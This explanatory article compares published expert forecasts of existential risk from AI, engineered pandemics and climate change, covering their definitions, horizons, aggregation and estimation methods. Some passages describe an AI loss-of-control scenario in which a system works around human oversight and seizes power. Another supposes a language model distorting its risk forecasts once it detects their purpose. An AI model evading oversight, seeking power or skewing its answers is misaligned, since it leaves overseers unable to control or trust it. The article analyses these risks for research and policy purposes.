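# Expert forecasts of existential risk from AI, engineered pandemics and climate change: what they say, when they place the danger, and how to compare them

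## What is being forecast, and by when

An existential risk forecast is a probability that some event will wipe out humanity, or permanently ruin its prospects, before a stated date. Philosophers, AI researchers, biosecurity scholars and experienced forecasters publish such numbers, mostly about artificial intelligence (AI), engineered pandemics, climate change and nuclear war. The numbers are judgements, since there are no past human extinctions from which to calculate a rate. In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) argues for using numbers anyway, because one reader could take "a grave risk of human extinction" to mean 1% and another 99%.

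Two of the best-known forecasts seem to conflict. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, put the existential risk over the coming century at about one in six, or 17%. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 people argued about long-run dangers for several months. Some were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accuracy on short-run questions. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1%.

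Ord and the superforecasters answered different questions. The superforecasters estimated the chance of extinction, which the organisers defined as a human population below 5,000. Ord estimated the chance of existential catastrophe, which covers extinction and any other permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, calls Ord's definition "strictly broader" and adds that his window runs to 2120.

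The extra twenty years in Ord's forecast explain little of the gap, because if the risk were the same every year, his one in six by 2120 would still be about 14% by 2100. His broader definition of the outcome could explain much more, but his headline figure does not separate extinction from other existential catastrophes, so we can't calculate how much. Some of the gap is probably disagreement about how large the risk is.

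### Four outcomes

Extinction is the death of all humans. The tournament's cut-off of 5,000 survivors is a practical stand-in for it.

Existential catastrophe is a wider idea than extinction. Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) set the pattern for later definitions by including any outcome that would "permanently and drastically curtail" the potential of intelligent life from Earth. Ord's *The Precipice* divides it into extinction, a collapse of civilisation with no recovery, and a dystopia with no way out. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives cases in which people survive: a war or pandemic leaves a small population at subsistence level and advanced technology never returns, an oppressive regime takes permanent control of the world, or extreme climate change permanently cuts the number of people the Earth can support. Greaves also points out that human extinction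 might not be a catastrophe, from an impartial point of view, if other intelligent, sentient beings took humanity's place and flourished. Most forecasters nonetheless treat every extinction as existential.

Global catastrophe has no agreed threshold. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) cites one proposal of 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, and another of deaths amounting to 10% of the world's population. The tournament used the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Covid-19 counts as a global catastrophe under the first definition but not under the other two. Ord's *The Precipice Revisited* puts its toll at more than 25 million deaths, about 0.3% of the people then alive.

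No event in the past century killed 10% of the world's population. Historians commonly put the deaths of the Second World War at 70 to 85 million, around 3% of the population at the time, and ÓhÉigeartaigh puts the 1918 influenza at 1% to 5%. Ten per cent of today's population is more than 800 million people, roughly ten times the death toll of the war and thirty times that of Covid-19.

Disempowerment means that humanity permanently loses control over its future while some or all people survive. The term comes up mostly in discussions of AI. The table applies the four definitions to invented events, using the tournament's thresholds for extinction and global catastrophe.

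| Event | Extinction | Existential catastrophe | Global catastrophe | Disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pandemic kills 15% of people in two years and society recovers | No | No | Yes | No |
| A disaster leaves 4,000 people alive, whose descendants rebuild | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| A worldwide dictatorship becomes permanent with few deaths | No | Yes | No | Depends on the wording |
| AI systems take permanent control and everyone survives | No | Usually | No | Yes |
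| Heat and famine kill 15% of people over fifty years and society recovers | No | No | No | No |

The scenario in the last row would mean more than a billion deaths, but it would not count under any of the columns. A five-year window suits wars and pandemics but can exclude a slow disaster altogether, so a low probability of "global catastrophe" from climate change may partly reflect the wording of the question.

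### Dates and horizons

The horizon of a forecast is the date by which the event must have happened. A timeline in this field usually means a set of probabilities that the event will happen by each of several dates, rather than a predicted year. The median superforecaster, for example, put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.0001% by 2030, 0.03% by 2050 and 0.38% by 2100. These figures are cumulative. The chance by 2100 includes the chance by 2050, so a consistent forecaster's numbers never fall for later horizons.

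Forecasters sometimes name a year, as in "AI will match human workers by 2040". This is often the date by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened, and they may see a considerable chance that it happens decades earlier or later. Most extinction forecasts, such as a 1% chance by 2100, don't give such a date, because the probability never gets near 50% within the period asked about.

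Forecasts for smaller events can exceed 50%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which covers a survey from May and June 2026, found that experts and superforecasters thought a major AI-driven harm event more likely than not by 2050. The survey's threshold for harm was far below the death of 10% of humanity, so the result is not evidence that those forecasters expect a global catastrophe by then.

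Forecasts also depend on which moment counts as the catastrophe. Asked about the one-in-six estimate in *#72*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord explained that he dates an existential catastrophe to the point of no return, when humanity loses its potential, even if the deaths come later. With an asteroid, that would be the last day on which a deflection mission or a food stockpile could have saved people. If warming passed a fatal threshold in 2090 and civilisation collapsed for good in 2250, Ord would count the catastrophe in this century, but a forecaster asked whether the population will fall below 5,000 by 2100 would have to answer no.

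### Medians, means and conditions

A group's forecast is usually the median, the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. For these risks, the median can be far from the mean, the ordinary average, because most people give small numbers and a few give very large ones. If five forecasters answer 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 50%, their median is 1% and their mean is 11.3%. If the highest answer were 90% instead of 50%, the mean would rise to 19.3% and the median would still be 1%. The median therefore describes a typical member of the group well but hides a worried minority, while one or two extreme answers can dominate the mean.

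The median forecast of total risk also need not equal the sum of the medians for each separate risk. If three forecasters each see a 9% danger from a single source and none from the others, the first from AI, the second from pandemics and the third from climate change, the median for each separate risk is zero, but the median for total risk is 9%. The tournament's organisers asked about total risk separately, so the published total may not match the sum of the other medians.

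A conditional forecast is a probability that assumes something else happens first. An unconditional forecast also accounts for the chance that it does not happen. For AI, Ord gave about a 50% chance that people would create something more intelligent than humanity within the century, and a 20% chance that, if they did, humanity would lose control of its future. Multiplying the two gives his unconditional forecast of 10%. Quoting the 20% without its condition would double his estimate.

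Assuming that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive can make a large difference to forecasts of extinction from AI. Among the 78 superforecasters who answered a follow-up survey, the median forecast in the tournament for extinction from AI by 2100 had been 0.225%. In the survey, their median was 1% when they assumed that AGI had arrived by 2070. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI systems that can fully substitute for human labour, or that transform the world as profoundly as such systems would. The 1% figure is more relevant to someone who is nearly certain that AGI will arrive by 2070.

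A forecast can also be conditional on policy. Ord's estimate of one in six already allows for people recognizing the dangers and acting on them. He told Wiblin and colleagues that his figure would have been about one in three if he had assumed that humanity would continue to mostly ignore the dangers. He also said that "business as usual" is hard to define, which is one reason he preferred the unconditional number.

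### How each danger could reach everyone

AI risks are usually divided into misuse and loss of control. In misuse, people use AI to fight more destructive wars, or to develop other dangerous technologies faster than governments can manage them. Loss of control, which ÓhÉigeartaigh describes as the route most directly linked to extinction, takes several steps. Developers build a system that outperforms people at planning and most other intellectual work, but its goals differ from the ones they meant to give it. Because human oversight stands in the way of those goals, the system works around it. It then changes the world to suit its goals, perhaps by altering the environment on a large scale, and people die because nothing in those goals protects them. Ord makes the case by comparison with other animals. Humans decide the fate of orangutans because humans have greater mental abilities, and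 they would lose that position to anything with greater abilities than theirs. Several teams in the tournament doubted the last step, arguing that millions of people live in very remote places and that an AI would have little reason to devote the resources needed to hunt them down. This is a serious objection to a forecast of extinction, but a much weaker one to a forecast of disempowerment, which need not involve killing anyone.

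Engineered pathogens could come from research that makes a disease more dangerous or from weapons programmes, and the release could be accidental or deliberate. The virus that causes foot-and-mouth disease in livestock, for example, escaped by accident from a British research site in 2007, and escaped again two weeks after the laboratory got its licence back. Ord sees most of the danger in deliberate design. Natural selection favours diseases that spread, and killing every host doesn't help a disease spread, but someone building a weapon might want to kill everyone. Extinction would still require the disease to reach almost everyone, including isolated groups. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks extinction is more plausible if a pandemic combines with other disasters. A pandemic that interrupted food, water and power supplies could also cause a civilisation to collapse without infecting everyone.

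For climate change, Ord breaks the problem into how much carbon people emit, how much warming it causes, and how much damage the warming does. Severe warming would bring deadly heat, drought, flooding and crop failure over large areas. Hunger and migration could then contribute to conflict between states, some of them with nuclear weapons. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that both Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill consider the direct risk of extinction very low, while Luke Kemp and colleagues reply that researchers have hardly explored the worst cases and that warming may make other threats worse. Forecasters may classify deaths from these indirect effects differently. If a failed harvest leads to a nuclear war, one forecaster may count the deaths under climate and another under war, so their estimates will differ even if they expect the same future.

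### Domain experts and superforecasters

Most of the estimates come from domain experts and superforecasters. Domain experts specialize in a particular risk, such as AI or pandemics, and an AI researcher is close to a layperson on pandemics. Superforecasters are generalists who earned the name through their accuracy in forecasting tournaments, mainly on political and economic questions that resolved within about two years. It is unclear whether that skill carries over to forecasts about 2100.

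Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that the tournament's domain experts were more pessimistic than its superforecasters, most of all about AI, and that four months of discussion did not change either group's forecasts much. The median domain expert gave extinction by 2100 a 6% chance, while the median superforecaster gave it 1%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall on 38 short-run questions that came due by mid-2025.

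## How the probabilities are produced

Methods for producing these probabilities range from one person's reflection to inference from bond prices. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reviews 67 published estimates covering 13 kinds of hazard. It grades the methods behind them on rigour (how well researchers can use the little evidence there is), uncertainty (how well they can measure and express their doubt), accessibility (whether a small team could do the work) and utility (how much the result helps with policy). The grades are informal, so they are a kind of expert judgement too.

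| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person's judgement | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Opinion surveys | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Delphi and similar group methods | Medium to high | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Weighting people by track record or reputation | Low to medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Extrapolation from past events, simple chains of steps | Low | Low | High | Low |
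| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | Medium to high | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapted scientific models | High | High | Very low | High |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

Scientific models get the best grades, but they take specialist skill and money, and there is no established science of AI takeover to adapt. Beard and colleagues found that 45% of their sources, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on somebody's opinion, without direct reference to data, a model or a formal argument.

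How accurate a probability estimate has to be depends on its use. Rowe and Beard (2018) point out in *Probabilities, Methodologies and the Evidence Base in Existential Risk Assessments* that someone deciding which danger to tackle first may only need to know which is more likely, while an insurer needs the probability itself.

### One person's judgement

Some probabilities are one person's judgment of the evidence. Ord's one in six is an example, as is p(doom), the AI industry's shorthand for a person's best guess at the chance of an AI catastrophe. There is no scientific way to determine those odds, as Axios noted in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). The term p(doom) also doesn't specify an outcome or a date, so two people who both say 10% may be forecasting different events.

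This method works for any risk, including one with no data at all, and requires almost no resources. Its main fault is that readers often can't see how the author got from the evidence to the number. Beard and colleagues mention studies of climate change and asteroids that present a good deal of evidence and then give a probability, with no specific method connecting the two. Individuals also tend to be overconfident and to favour evidence that confirms what they think, especially once they have put their name to a figure. A few hours of training can teach most people to state their uncertainty reliably, but few of the people who made these estimates report having had any.

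Some figures were meant as assumptions, not forecasts. In a 2006 review of the economics of climate change for the British government, Nicholas Stern assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, which comes to about 9.5% over a century. He used this assumption to justify giving slightly less weight to the welfare of future people, since they might not exist. Rowe and Beard warn that numbers chosen for such purposes are easy to misapply.

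Single authors can improve their estimates by explaining how they reached them. Beard and colleagues describe several techniques for this that Bruce Tonn and Dorian Stiefel set out in 2013. An author can imagine one route to extinction at a time, judge what share of possible futures it represents, and continue until no important route is left. Or the author can state separately how far each piece of evidence supports survival and how far it supports extinction. For example, human adaptability might give 30% support to surviving the next thousand years and 10% to not surviving, with the other 60% assigned to neither. Beard and colleagues thought nobody had yet applied these techniques well to existential risk.

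### Surveys and Delphi rounds

In a survey, researchers put the same question to many experts and usually publish the median. If each answer combines knowledge with random error, and the experts judge independently, the errors partly cancel out. But people who read the same papers, work at the same few institutions or fill in the form at the same conference probably share some of their errors, and a larger sample won't remove an error that everyone shares. Surveys are the usual method for AI, where there are plenty of specialists and very little data.

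Experts may also reject the question. When David Manheim asked specialists in infectious disease about a natural disease that kills a billion people, they disputed that this could ever happen. An ordinary questionnaire might have recorded these first reactions as probabilities of zero. According to Beard and colleagues, Manheim then asked the specialists for a fundamental reason why it was impossible, and had them think through what properties such a disease would need. By the end only one still called it impossible, arguing that public health measures would always be enough to stop it. The experts gave reasonably similar answers but refused to let Manheim quote them, because they thought that even discussing such events could damage their reputations.

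The Delphi technique, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, lets experts learn from one another. Each expert answers alone and gives reasons. A facilitator then sends everyone an anonymous summary of the numbers and reasons, and people with extreme answers have to justify them. Everyone answers again, sometimes over several rounds. Researchers get revised estimates and a record of the arguments. The method suits questions that cross disciplines, such as those about engineered pandemics, where virologists understand the disease and security scholars understand the attackers.

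Agreement at the end of a Delphi study is weak evidence of accuracy, because the organisers choose the panel and some participants move towards the middle to avoid being difficult. Discussion can also push people into opposing camps. In a variant called the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), experts argue openly but submit their final numbers in private, and nobody asks them to agree. When Beard and colleagues wrote, no one had used Delphi to put a number on existential risk, though researchers at MIT have since run a Delphi study on AI. Careful questioning doesn't remove ignorance. Jonathan Bamber and Willy Aspinall used a structured method to ask experts how much melting ice sheets would raise the sea, and reported that the experts remained "exceedingly uncertain" about the key question.

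Organisers can also give more weight to experts who do well on test questions with known answers. Beard and colleagues think this method works poorly for human extinction, because there are no past cases to test experts on.

### Tournaments and reciprocal scoring

In a forecasting tournament, participants give probabilities for many events, and the organisers score them when the outcomes are known. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 70% scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and on average forecasters do best by reporting what they believe.

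Awarding prizes once the outcome is known works well for an election next year, but it is impractical for forecasts that run to 2100. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argue that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback is slow and good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. They favour adding reciprocal scoring, which Karger, Monrad and colleagues proposed in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021). The XPT used it for forecasts beyond 2030.

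Suppose two forecasters, Ana and Ben, are estimating the chance that an engineered pandemic kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100.

1. Each privately writes down a probability. Ana writes 4% and Ben writes 1%.
2. Each privately predicts what the other wrote. Ana predicts 2% for Ben, and Ben predicts 1% for Ana.
3. The organiser compares the predictions with the answers. Ana is off by one percentage point and Ben by three, so Ana wins the prize straight away.

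In the XPT, participants predicted the forecasts of the experts and superforecasters as groups, but the principle was the same.

The score is connected to the truth about pandemics only through what the forecasters expect of each other. If Ana thinks that Ben will study the evidence and try to be right, her best prediction of his answer is whatever the evidence supports, so she has a reason to study it too. Ben can reason the same way about Ana. Scott Alexander's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if everyone expects the others to aim for accuracy, the accurate answer is the natural one for them to converge on.

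Ana and Ben could also get a perfect score by agreeing on a wrong number. If they belonged to a club where everyone said 1%, both could write and predict 1%, even if the real risk were 10%.

Karger, Monrad and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on questions whose outcomes they could check. They randomly assigned forecasters to different scoring rules. Those under reciprocal scoring were as accurate as those scored on real outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than a control group. This is good evidence that the incentive works for questions that resolve soon, but it can't show that people who predict one another well also make better forecasts about 2100.

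XPT participants with high reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of risk. Among the 16 superforecasters in the top fifth, the median forecast of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. For the five domain experts in the top fifth it was 0.24%, compared with 3% for all the AI experts. If reciprocal skill is a sign of accuracy, the lower numbers deserve more weight. But Hadshar cautions that superforecasters got higher scores because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, while the two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together, so they may simply know one another's habits. People also tend to assume that others think as they do, which would help anyone whose own view was already close to the group's.

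### Chains of conditional steps

A forecaster can also split one hard question into several easier ones. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), a report he wrote while working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He gave a probability to each of six premises, assuming that all the earlier ones were true. The premises concern what he calls APS systems, which outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as hacking, persuasion or scientific research. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they have a reasonably accurate picture of what gaining power would let them do.

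In 2023 the company Good Judgment asked superforecasters to assign probabilities to the same premises. Carlsmith published the median answers in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023). The table shows both sets of numbers, with the running product after each step.

| Premise (by 2070, if the earlier ones hold) | Carlsmith | Product so far | Super-forecasters | Product so far |
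|---|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% | 58% | 41.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 25% | 10.4% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
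| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith's figures multiply to about 5%. The superforecasters disagree with Carlsmith mainly about the fourth and fifth premises, which they give a combined probability of about 1%, compared with Carlsmith's 26%. They think humanity is very unlikely to lose power for good even if the first three premises hold. They were more worried than Carlsmith about those three, and their probabilities for them multiply to twice as much. The last premise is largely a question of ethics, and Carlsmith sees little reason to defer to forecasters on it.

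Carlsmith told readers to put very little weight on the 5%. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 0.1% to 40%. His central estimate also moved between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood. Rohin Shah put in his own numbers without looking at Carlsmith's and reported in the *Alignment Newsletter* that he got 3% and would probably raise it to 4%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% by 2070. In November 2025, in a post about leaving Open Philanthropy for the AI company Anthropic, he wrote of a "double-digit" probability that the technology such companies are building will destroy humanity's future. He didn't say by when, so this isn't a straightforward update of the earlier figures. If the first premise is now treated as certain, given the progress since 2021, Carlsmith's other five numbers give about 8%.

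Critics object that long chains push the final probability down. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* and illustrates it with Nate Silver's forecast about the 2016 US election. Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination and gave Trump a 50% chance at each, or less than 2% overall. After Trump had cleared four of them, Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of the nomination, while prediction markets gave Trump 74%. In a passage that Jeff Kaufman quotes in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Yudkowsky suggests that Silver had failed to imagine how his own view of Trump would change as Trump cleared each hurdle. A candidate who has already won several contests is probably stronger than he looked at the start. Similarly, if AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage despite precautions, human defences are probably weaker than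 they look today.

People are also reluctant to give very high probabilities. Ten steps at 90% each multiply to 35%, but ten steps at 98% multiply to 82%. A forecaster who won't go as high as 98% can therefore make almost anything look unlikely by adding steps, as Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* warns. A chain of steps also leaves out other routes to the same outcome. Eli Lifland, in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, thinks Carlsmith should instead have considered what humanity must get right for catastrophe to become very unlikely.

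Carlsmith accepts that his product is a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true. In the discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, though, he doubted that the missing routes made up more than about half of the risk. He argues that a single direct guess may hide the steps that have to happen. When he reworked the argument with three premises, he again got about 5%, although by then he was used to thinking in terms of six. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes how listing many routes to disaster can bias the answer upwards. Ten independent routes at 5% each give a 40% chance that at least one happens, but if the right figure for each is 1%, the total is under 10%.

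The superforecasters' answers give the critics some support. Their median estimates for the individual steps multiply to 0.2%, but their median was 1% when they estimated the whole chain directly. Some of that gap may come from multiplying medians. Suppose three forecasters give two steps 60% and 10%, 10% and 60%, and 10% and 10%. The median for each step is 10%, so the medians multiply to 1%, but the forecasters' own products are 6%, 6% and 1%, with a median of 6%. Even a fivefold bias would be small compared with the 400-fold range that Carlsmith found by varying his premises.

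Estimates made by multiplying a chain of probabilities can differ by far more than that. To estimate the chance that research on dangerous flu strains starts a pandemic, Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby multiplied the chance that a laboratory worker catches the virus by the chance that it then escapes. Ron Fouchier used the same model, but according to Beard and colleagues, his result differed from theirs by a factor of more than ten million.

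Engineers use a fault tree when a disaster can happen in more than one way. They start from the disaster and work backwards, joining causes with "and" where all of them must happen and with "or" where any one is enough. A Bayesian network also allows for causes that affect one another, but someone has to estimate the connections. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that five factors have ten possible pairwise connections and ten factors have 45. Most people who model AI risk avoid this by treating the factors as independent, although an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably good at evading detection too.

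### Base rates

A base rate is the frequency of an event in the past. Researchers count the large asteroid impacts or volcanic eruptions in the geological record, divide by the number of years, and get an annual hazard. Short records are unreliable for rare events. If an asteroid of a certain size has a 0.4% chance of hitting Earth each year, a century of records has a two in three chance of containing no impact. Gordon Woo therefore recommends counting near misses as well.

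If no event of the relevant size has ever happened, researchers can fit a curve to the smaller ones and extend it. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie did this for deaths from biological attacks. They assumed a power law, under which enormous events are rare but still likely enough to worry about. A study of flu pandemics assumed an exponential curve instead, under which the probability falls much faster as events get larger. A few dozen modest events can't show which curve is right for a disaster a thousand times larger, so the estimate depends heavily on which curve researchers assume.

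*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses the length of humanity's survival to limit the natural risk of extinction. Homo sapiens has existed for about 200,000 years. If the chance of natural extinction were a constant *h* each year, the chance of surviving *T* years would be about e^(−*hT*). With *h* at 1 in 14,000 and *T* at 200,000, *hT* is about 14.3, and e^(−14.3) is less than one in a million, so the true natural rate is almost certainly lower. A rate of 1 in 87,000 would have given humans a 10% chance of surviving this long, and the researchers think the true rate is probably below that too. For the whole genus Homo, which goes back about two million years, the same 10% threshold gives a limit of 1 in 870,000 per year, or roughly 0.01% per century. Observation selection effects complicate the argument, since nobody could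 observe a record that ended in human extinction, but the researchers judge that these effects are unlikely to change the bound much.

The bound can't be extended to human-made risks, because they didn't exist for almost all of those 200,000 years. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years. Even if they had carried a 1% chance of extinction every year, humanity would have had a 44% chance of surviving until now, so its survival is only weak evidence that the risk is lower. Scientists have been able to engineer viruses for less time than that, and AI systems that outperform people at hacking or research are newer still. Past warming provides more evidence about climate change, but none of it occurred when eight billion people depended on farming and trade.

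Richard Gott drew a different conclusion from the same 200,000 years. His version of the doomsday argument assumes that people alive today are at no special point in human history, so there is only a 2.5% chance that they live in its last 2.5%. If they don't, humanity has at least 200,000 ÷ 39 years left, or about 5,100. Fergus Simpson's version gives a 20% chance of extinction within a century. Beard and colleagues rate such arguments Very Low on everything except accessibility, but see some use for them in choosing a starting probability before looking at the evidence for particular dangers.

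### Physical and epidemiological models

Climate scientists and epidemiologists can work from equations tested against observations. Climate scientists calculate warming from greenhouse gas emissions, and epidemiologists calculate infections and deaths from how easily a disease spreads and how often it kills. In the simplest epidemic model, people mix at random and never change their behaviour. The share of the population that eventually catches the disease, *z*, then satisfies *z* = 1 − e^(−*Rz*), where *R* is the number of people each patient infects at the start. If *R* is 3, about 94% of people catch it. Researchers run a model many times with different inputs to get a range of outcomes and a probability for each.

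These models are weak at the extremes. Scientists mostly design them for ordinary outbreaks and moderate warming, so a run that ends in catastrophe is an outlier, and experts can reasonably disagree about whether it shows a real danger or a fault in the model. Beard and colleagues are wary of outsiders who "correct" the results of a large climate model without the resources to rebuild it. The models also give their results in degrees of warming or numbers of deaths. To get from six degrees of warming to the end of humanity, a forecaster has to make assumptions about harvests, wars and recovery, so the estimate again depends on personal judgement.

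Some of these probabilities are ranges. In 2013, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, said it was "very unlikely" that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the planet by more than 6°C. The IPCC uses that phrase to mean a chance of 0% to 10%. Rowe and Beard complain that policymakers and journalists tend to reduce such a range to its middle or one of its ends. They also think that if the top of a range stays high after decades of research, people should take the risk very seriously.

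### Market prices

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum, such as $1, if an event happens. A price of 30 cents then implies a probability of roughly 30%. This can't work for extinction, because nobody would be alive to collect the payment, so even a trader who was sure of extinction would have no reason to buy the contract. Beard and colleagues report that when the forecasting site Metaculus opened a question on extinction by 2100, it could only ask its users to answer "in good faith". They also mention a proposal to trade something useful in a disaster, such as places in a shelter. Traders could also bet on lesser events, such as a terrorist group setting off a nuclear weapon.

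People who disagree about the probability of extinction can still make a deal if the pessimist gets the money first. The interest rate each will accept depends on the probability they assign to extinction. Suppose Ana thinks there is a 20% chance that humanity will be extinct by 2050, and Ben thinks it is 1%. Ben gives Ana $100 now, and Ana promises to repay him in 2050. Leaving ordinary interest aside, Ana should be willing to promise up to $125, because she thinks there is only an 80% chance she will have to pay. Ben should accept anything above about $101.

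Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish applied similar reasoning to the whole economy in *AGI and the EMH* (2023). EMH stands for the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices reflect the available information. People have little reason to save if they expect to die soon, or if they expect AI to make them rich, since an extra dollar will then matter less to them. Both groups save less and borrow more, which pushes up the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation. In a standard economic model that rate is roughly ρ + δ + θ*g*, where ρ is people's impatience, δ is the annual chance of extinction, *g* is the growth of consumption, and θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Long-term real rates were low at the time, so the three economists concluded that investors as a group didn't expect AI to transform the economy or destroy humanity in the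 next 30 years.

This is better evidence against an economic boom than against extinction. A 5% chance of extinction between 2022 and 2070, spread evenly, is an annual hazard of about 0.1%. That would add about a tenth of a percentage point to interest rates, too little to distinguish from the effects of inflation, government borrowing and central banks. If θ is 1, expecting growth of 10% a year instead of 2% would add eight percentage points. Traders may also not have thought hard about AI, and anyone who thinks they underestimate the risk of extinction can profit only by spending borrowed money early, or if other traders change their minds in time. Even so, Carlsmith says he became "somewhat more skeptical" of his own view partly because markets showed no sign of explosive growth ahead. The conclusion is based on prices in early 2023, and more recent prices could support a different one.

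### Language models as forecasters

Some researchers now use AI systems to help estimate the risks from AI. Jackson and colleagues, whose work focused on cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and some kinds of loss of control, discussed the idea at a workshop with 22 experts. Few people know both a field such as virology and the abilities of current AI, and interviewing them properly is slow and expensive. But researchers can ask a language model thousands of narrow questions, such as how much an AI assistant would improve an attacker's chance of completing one stage of a cyberattack.

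Malcolm Murray and colleagues divide an attack into steps and collect estimates for each step from human experts or from language models playing the part of experts. They then turn the estimates into probability distributions and run many random simulations to produce a range for the expected damage per year. The result is much more specific than a p(doom), but it covers only the scenarios the researchers chose to model, so it may leave out a large share of the total risk.

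The evidence on whether language models do this well is mixed. Jackson and colleagues cite work in which the models' estimates closely matched human experts' estimates or known answers. They also cite a study in which the models favoured situations that were common in their training data, and different models gave inconsistent answers. A match with human experts is hard to interpret, because a model trained on the experts' writings may only be repeating them.

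Using language models to forecast AI risk is also circular, because the systems making the estimates are of the same kind as the systems being assessed. A sufficiently capable model might detect the purpose of the question and distort its answer, and researchers have no record of AI catastrophes to check that answer against. Jackson and colleagues suggest using language models inside a structured process such as Delphi, with human experts overseeing the results. They think policymakers may trust a human panel more, even where a language model forecasts better.

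## Forecasts that rate several risks together

If one group puts the risk from AI at 5% and another puts the risk from climate change at 0.1%, the gap may partly reflect differences between the groups, because some people give high numbers for everything. In the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute found that participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for pathogens and nuclear weapons. Studies in which the same people rate several risks largely avoid this problem, at least where the definitions and dates are the same. Such studies are better evidence of how the risks rank than of how large they are.

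### The Oxford survey of 2008

In July 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom gave an informal questionnaire to participants at an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks. They published the median answers in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (2008). For each danger, participants estimated the chance that it would kill at least a million people, at least a billion, or everyone before 2100.

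| Danger | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons based on molecular nanotechnology | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| The largest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| The largest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| The largest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
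| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Any cause | – | – | 19% |

Molecular nanotechnology, the hypothetical construction of machines atom by atom, tied with AI for first place. Neither Ord nor the XPT's organisers later gave it its own category, so later experts may take a danger less seriously even if it once ranked high.

The respondents gave AI the same 5% chance of killing a billion people as of killing everyone. They apparently thought that an AI able to kill a billion people would go on to kill everyone else. They thought nuclear war was ten times as likely to kill a billion people as to cause extinction.

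Sandberg and Bostrom didn't ask about climate change. They advised readers to treat the results with caution, and there are good reasons to. Everyone who answered had chosen to attend a conference on catastrophic risks. Sandberg and Bostrom also left out blank answers, which would push the medians up if some people skipped a question because they thought the probability was zero.

### Ord's table and his later revisions

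Ord's one in six comes from a table in *The Precipice* that covers natural and human-made dangers over the century to 2120.

| Danger | Ord's estimate | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| AI whose goals conflict with humanity's | 1 in 10 | 10% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Human-made dangers nobody has foreseen | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Other human-made dangers | 1 in 50 | 2% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
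| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
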